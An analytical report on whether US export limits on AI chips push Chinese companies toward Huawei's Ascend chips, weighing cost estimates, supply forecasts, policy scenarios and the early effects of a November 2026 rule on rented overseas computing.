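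The argument is that when a Chinese company cannot get enough Nvidia chips, it buys Huawei's Ascend chips instead, and its money helps pay for the next generation. Its engineers find faults and write missing software, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Once the chips and software are good enough, Huawei can sell them abroad, where Nvidia would otherwise have had the market to itself.

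Huawei has recovered from American restrictions before. The first Trump administration cut off its access to American technology in 2019, and four years later Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, according to the Brookings commentary. In 2025 Kyle Chan, a China analyst at Brookings, warned that American chipmakers could soon reach a point of no return in China. According to the commentary, they have now passed it.

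Money is already going into memory, the part of the supply chain that most limits Ascend production. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, which also has a long-term deal with Tencent, according to the analysis by Cunningham and the newsletter Tech Buzz China. CXMT's shares rose almost 500% on their first day of trading. CXMT mostly makes ordinary memory, so only part of this money is likely to pay for the HBM that Ascends need.

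Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has weakened the argument that export limits help Huawei by overstating it. In May 2026 he said that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was flourishing in Nvidia's absence, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. But Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad, which they would hardly have done if they had enough chips at home. The argument depends on a shortage that sends customers to Huawei. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making it, since Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025.

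Geopolitical Monitor, a publication on international affairs, makes a more careful case that the controls slow China's development of domestic chips and software but also make it inevitable. It argues that US policy reversals have made the supply of American chips too unreliable to plan around.

### The case that the limits mostly set a price

Cunningham and Tech Buzz China conclude that China's domestic AI hardware is "approaching practical self-sufficiency", though with a substantial loss of efficiency. They think the limits can slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but may increasingly affect how companies design models and clusters more than whether they can build them. Their best example is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan designed around chips with little memory.

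A rough calculation shows how the price differs between serving and training. Renting one of Nvidia's B300s at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour costs about $63,000 a year. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. With Cunningham's ratios, replacing the B300 would cost:

for serving: 3 to 5 Ascends × $20,000 = $60,000 to $100,000

for frontier training: 8 to 10 Ascends × $20,000 = $160,000 to $200,000

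The rent covers the server, building and electricity, while the Ascend figures cover only the chips. But a company that buys chips can use them for several years. For serving, buying Ascends costs about as much as one to one and a half years of rent, which many companies could accept. For frontier training, it costs around three years of rent, and the buyer would also have to house, connect and maintain eight to ten times as many chips.

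This calculation only works for a company that can get the chips. Benjamin Ho of the investment bank Maybank says that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*). The export limits still determine what a company facing that wait can build next year.

### How much does pre-training matter?

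Cunningham estimates that the final pre-training run takes a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, so domestic chips could already do much of that computing. Serving users adds a great deal more computing of the kind that suits domestic chips.

The benefits of post-training and serving depend on the quality of the pre-trained model. Post-training can improve a weak model only so far, and cheap serving does little for a company whose customers prefer a rival's model. Chinese developers seem to agree, because they kept their scarcest chips for pre-training when they had a choice.

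The Brookings commentary questions how much being at the frontier matters. It argues that Chinese officials measure success by how widely businesses use AI, and that a model a few months behind is good enough for most businesses. By some estimates, Chinese models cost on average a sixth as much per token as American ones. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If wide use is the goal, serving capacity matters most, and domestic chips do best at serving. But wide use also takes a lot of chips, so the production shortage would still hold China back.

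Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, traces much of the American disagreement over export limits to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei and other supporters of strict controls think this could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage. If so, delaying China by even a year would be very valuable, whatever happened to Huawei afterwards. Huang expects AI to develop more gradually, which makes the long-term contest for customers more important. The two sides could therefore want opposite policies even if they agreed on every estimate of chip production.

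### Does experience with domestic chips compound?

Companies have made rapid gains in their early work with domestic chips. The team that post-trained DeepSeek V4 Pro on Ascends nearly tripled the useful work it got from each chip, and Meituan went from about 1,000 domestic chips to 50,000 in three years. DeepSeek has published its Ascend code, so some of this knowledge spreads to other companies.

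Better software can make Ascend chips only somewhat more productive. The V4 Pro team reached an MFU of about 34%, and a well-run Nvidia cluster reaches about 40%. Matching that would make the same Ascends only about 18% more productive. Better reliability could help more. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster may make progress as little as 40% of the time, in which case perfect reliability would make it two and a half times as productive. But Nvidia produces more than 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

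Huang's argument therefore holds over the long run only if experience improves the chips and the factories as well as the software. DeepSeek reportedly advises Huawei on chip design, so customers can help improve the chips. They help the factories less directly. Higher sales can pay for production lines at SMIC and CXMT, but the US also restricts the machines those lines need. Limits on finished chips bring Huawei more customers, but critics who discuss only those limits overlook the limits on memory and chipmaking equipment, which make those customers harder to supply.

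### Does supply grow faster than demand?

McGuire argues that China's shortage will get worse, because the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The table compares that trend with McGuire's most generous forecast for Huawei, measured in TPP, with 2025 set to 1. The second row does not account for chips that wear out.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
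| Huawei's output in that year | 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Huawei's total output since the start of 2025 | 1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Computing for one frontier training run | 1 | 4.2 | 17.6 |

Even if every Ascend chip stayed in use, their total computing power would grow more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. McGuire's central forecast cuts the number of chips by the same half in every year, so the growth rate doesn't change.

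Cunningham argues that a fixed measure of training compute can mislead, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. Training Kimi K3 took only about a quarter of the 10²⁶ FLOP that people often use as shorthand for a frontier run, yet Western commentators placed it at the frontier. If Chinese developers can keep doing this, their demand for chips will grow much more slowly than the trend. But American developers can use many of the same methods, and they have more chips.

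Cunningham's estimate also suggests that chip supply leaves little room for larger models. If the next generation took 4.2 times as much computing as Kimi K3, a project would need 210,000 to 420,000 Ascend 950s instead of 50,000 to 100,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the training version in 2026. One or two companies can get enough chips for a project today, but soon none could unless production rises quickly.

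Rhodium Group has modelled how the balance of computing power might change under two American policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. The table shows how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese companies.

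| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap from 6 to 12, which implies that about half of Chinese companies' computing would otherwise come from the sources it cuts off. That fits ChinaTalk's central estimates, in which rented and smuggled chips make up 52% of the total.

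The gap between the United States and China in 2030 depends mostly on how fast China can expand its own chip production, and on whether American policy affects that speed. If Huang is right that strict limits make Chinese production grow quickly and looser ones keep it slow, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger advantage for only a few years. If Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap whether that growth is fast or slow.

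### What would have happened without the limits?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls on AI chips began in October 2022. In 2015, the government published its Made in China 2025 plan, which set targets for self-reliance in semiconductors. CXMT was founded two years later, and Geopolitical Monitor estimates that various levels of government have invested 220 billion yuan in expanding its production. Lifting the controls would therefore probably not end Beijing's ambition.

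The export limits probably did more to change the behaviour of private companies than to change state funding. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei, a direct competitor, while they could buy as many Nvidia A100s as they wanted. Without the limits, Chinese chipmakers would probably still have had state money, but fewer demanding customers.

Without the export controls, Chinese AI developers would also have had far more computing power. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Supporters see denying China that computing power as the controls' main achievement.

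China's refusal to admit some Nvidia chips makes it harder to say how much of the present shortage is due to US export limits. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 5 November that China had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips have about two thirds of the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Nvidia shipped some H200s to Chinese customers under licence, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to EconoTimes.

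In December 2025, McGuire thought Beijing was refusing the H20 to win better terms. Beijing's refusal of the stronger H200 makes that explanation less convincing, because by then it had been offered much better terms. But keeping these chips out of China did less harm to Chinese developers while they could rent newer ones in Malaysia. If Beijing starts letting H200s in now that renting is harder, that will suggest the shortage hurts more than officials have admitted.

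### The cut in rented capacity

The November rule is the most direct test of substitution so far because it threatens a large source of computing from a known date. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, cited by Kok and colleagues, estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected this overseas capacity to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is about twice the computing power of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

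Companies and their lenders reacted within days. The table combines accounts from Kok and colleagues, KIberblick, and a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

| Company | Reported effect | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 has slipped from November to the end of the year, and perhaps into 2027 | Anonymous |
| Moonshot AI | Major releases could come every 12 months or more instead of every six, putting Kimi K4 in mid-2027 | Anonymous, and only if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |
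| Tencent | Up to half of a 2027 Nvidia budget of at least 30 billion yuan may go to domestic suppliers | Anonymous |
| Tencent | A future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop | Tencent's president |
| Alibaba | It could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres | Alibaba's chief executive |
| ByteDance | Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve it | Press report |

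The consultancy SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

Supporters of the limits can cite the delays and the expected slowdown in spending. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. If domestic chips could fully replace Nvidia's, companies would buy those instead and total spending would stay about the same. The slowdown may be partly due to a shortage of chips, since Ho says SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

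Huang's side can cite Chinese companies' plans for the remaining money. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, while Alibaba plans to spend more on its T-Head chips and ByteDance on its own designs. If Tencent loses access to Nvidia chips altogether, most of that budget will go to domestic suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that the rally in AI chip stocks extends to makers of chipmaking equipment, packaging and memory. Higher share prices make it easier for these companies to raise money for new factories.

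Both readings can be right because they concern different periods. An order that Huawei cannot fill this year is evidence of a shortage now and a reason to build more capacity for later. Experts quoted by AFP said that the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own (Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026)).

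Substitution is also harder for some companies than for others. Ho thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed, because they invested early in data centres and hardware in China. Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, since they would have to rent computing from their rivals. Moonshot could fall behind the leading developers in a shortage that would only make Alibaba lose some money.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train more at home and run more inference abroad, reversing the present arrangement. This fits the new rule because a company can serve users from many small sites that each stay under the licence threshold.

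### Why the first weeks settle little

Chinese companies have probably lost little of the computing they were already renting. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and suppliers have until 21 December to deliver chips that were already on their way. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have not decided how much money to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Most of the reported effects are therefore forecasts or plans.

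The only delay so far is also hard to attribute to the rule. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, so the model was probably already late. According to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), CNBC expects that the shortage of Nvidia chips and American efforts to limit distillation (training on another model's answers) could together widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027, but nobody has separated the two effects.

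Slower releases in 2027 would not settle the argument either, because McGuire, Huang and Cunningham could all have predicted them. They disagree more about 2028 and later, when any factories that companies pay for now could be producing chips. McGuire's forecast of a worsening shortage will look right if Chinese developers are still waiting a year for Ascends by then, while Huang's forecast will look right if the queues are gone and Huawei is selling large numbers of chips abroad. DeepSeek's V5 may provide earlier evidence for Cunningham's view, if DeepSeek does train it on Ascends and it performs nearly as well as the best American models.
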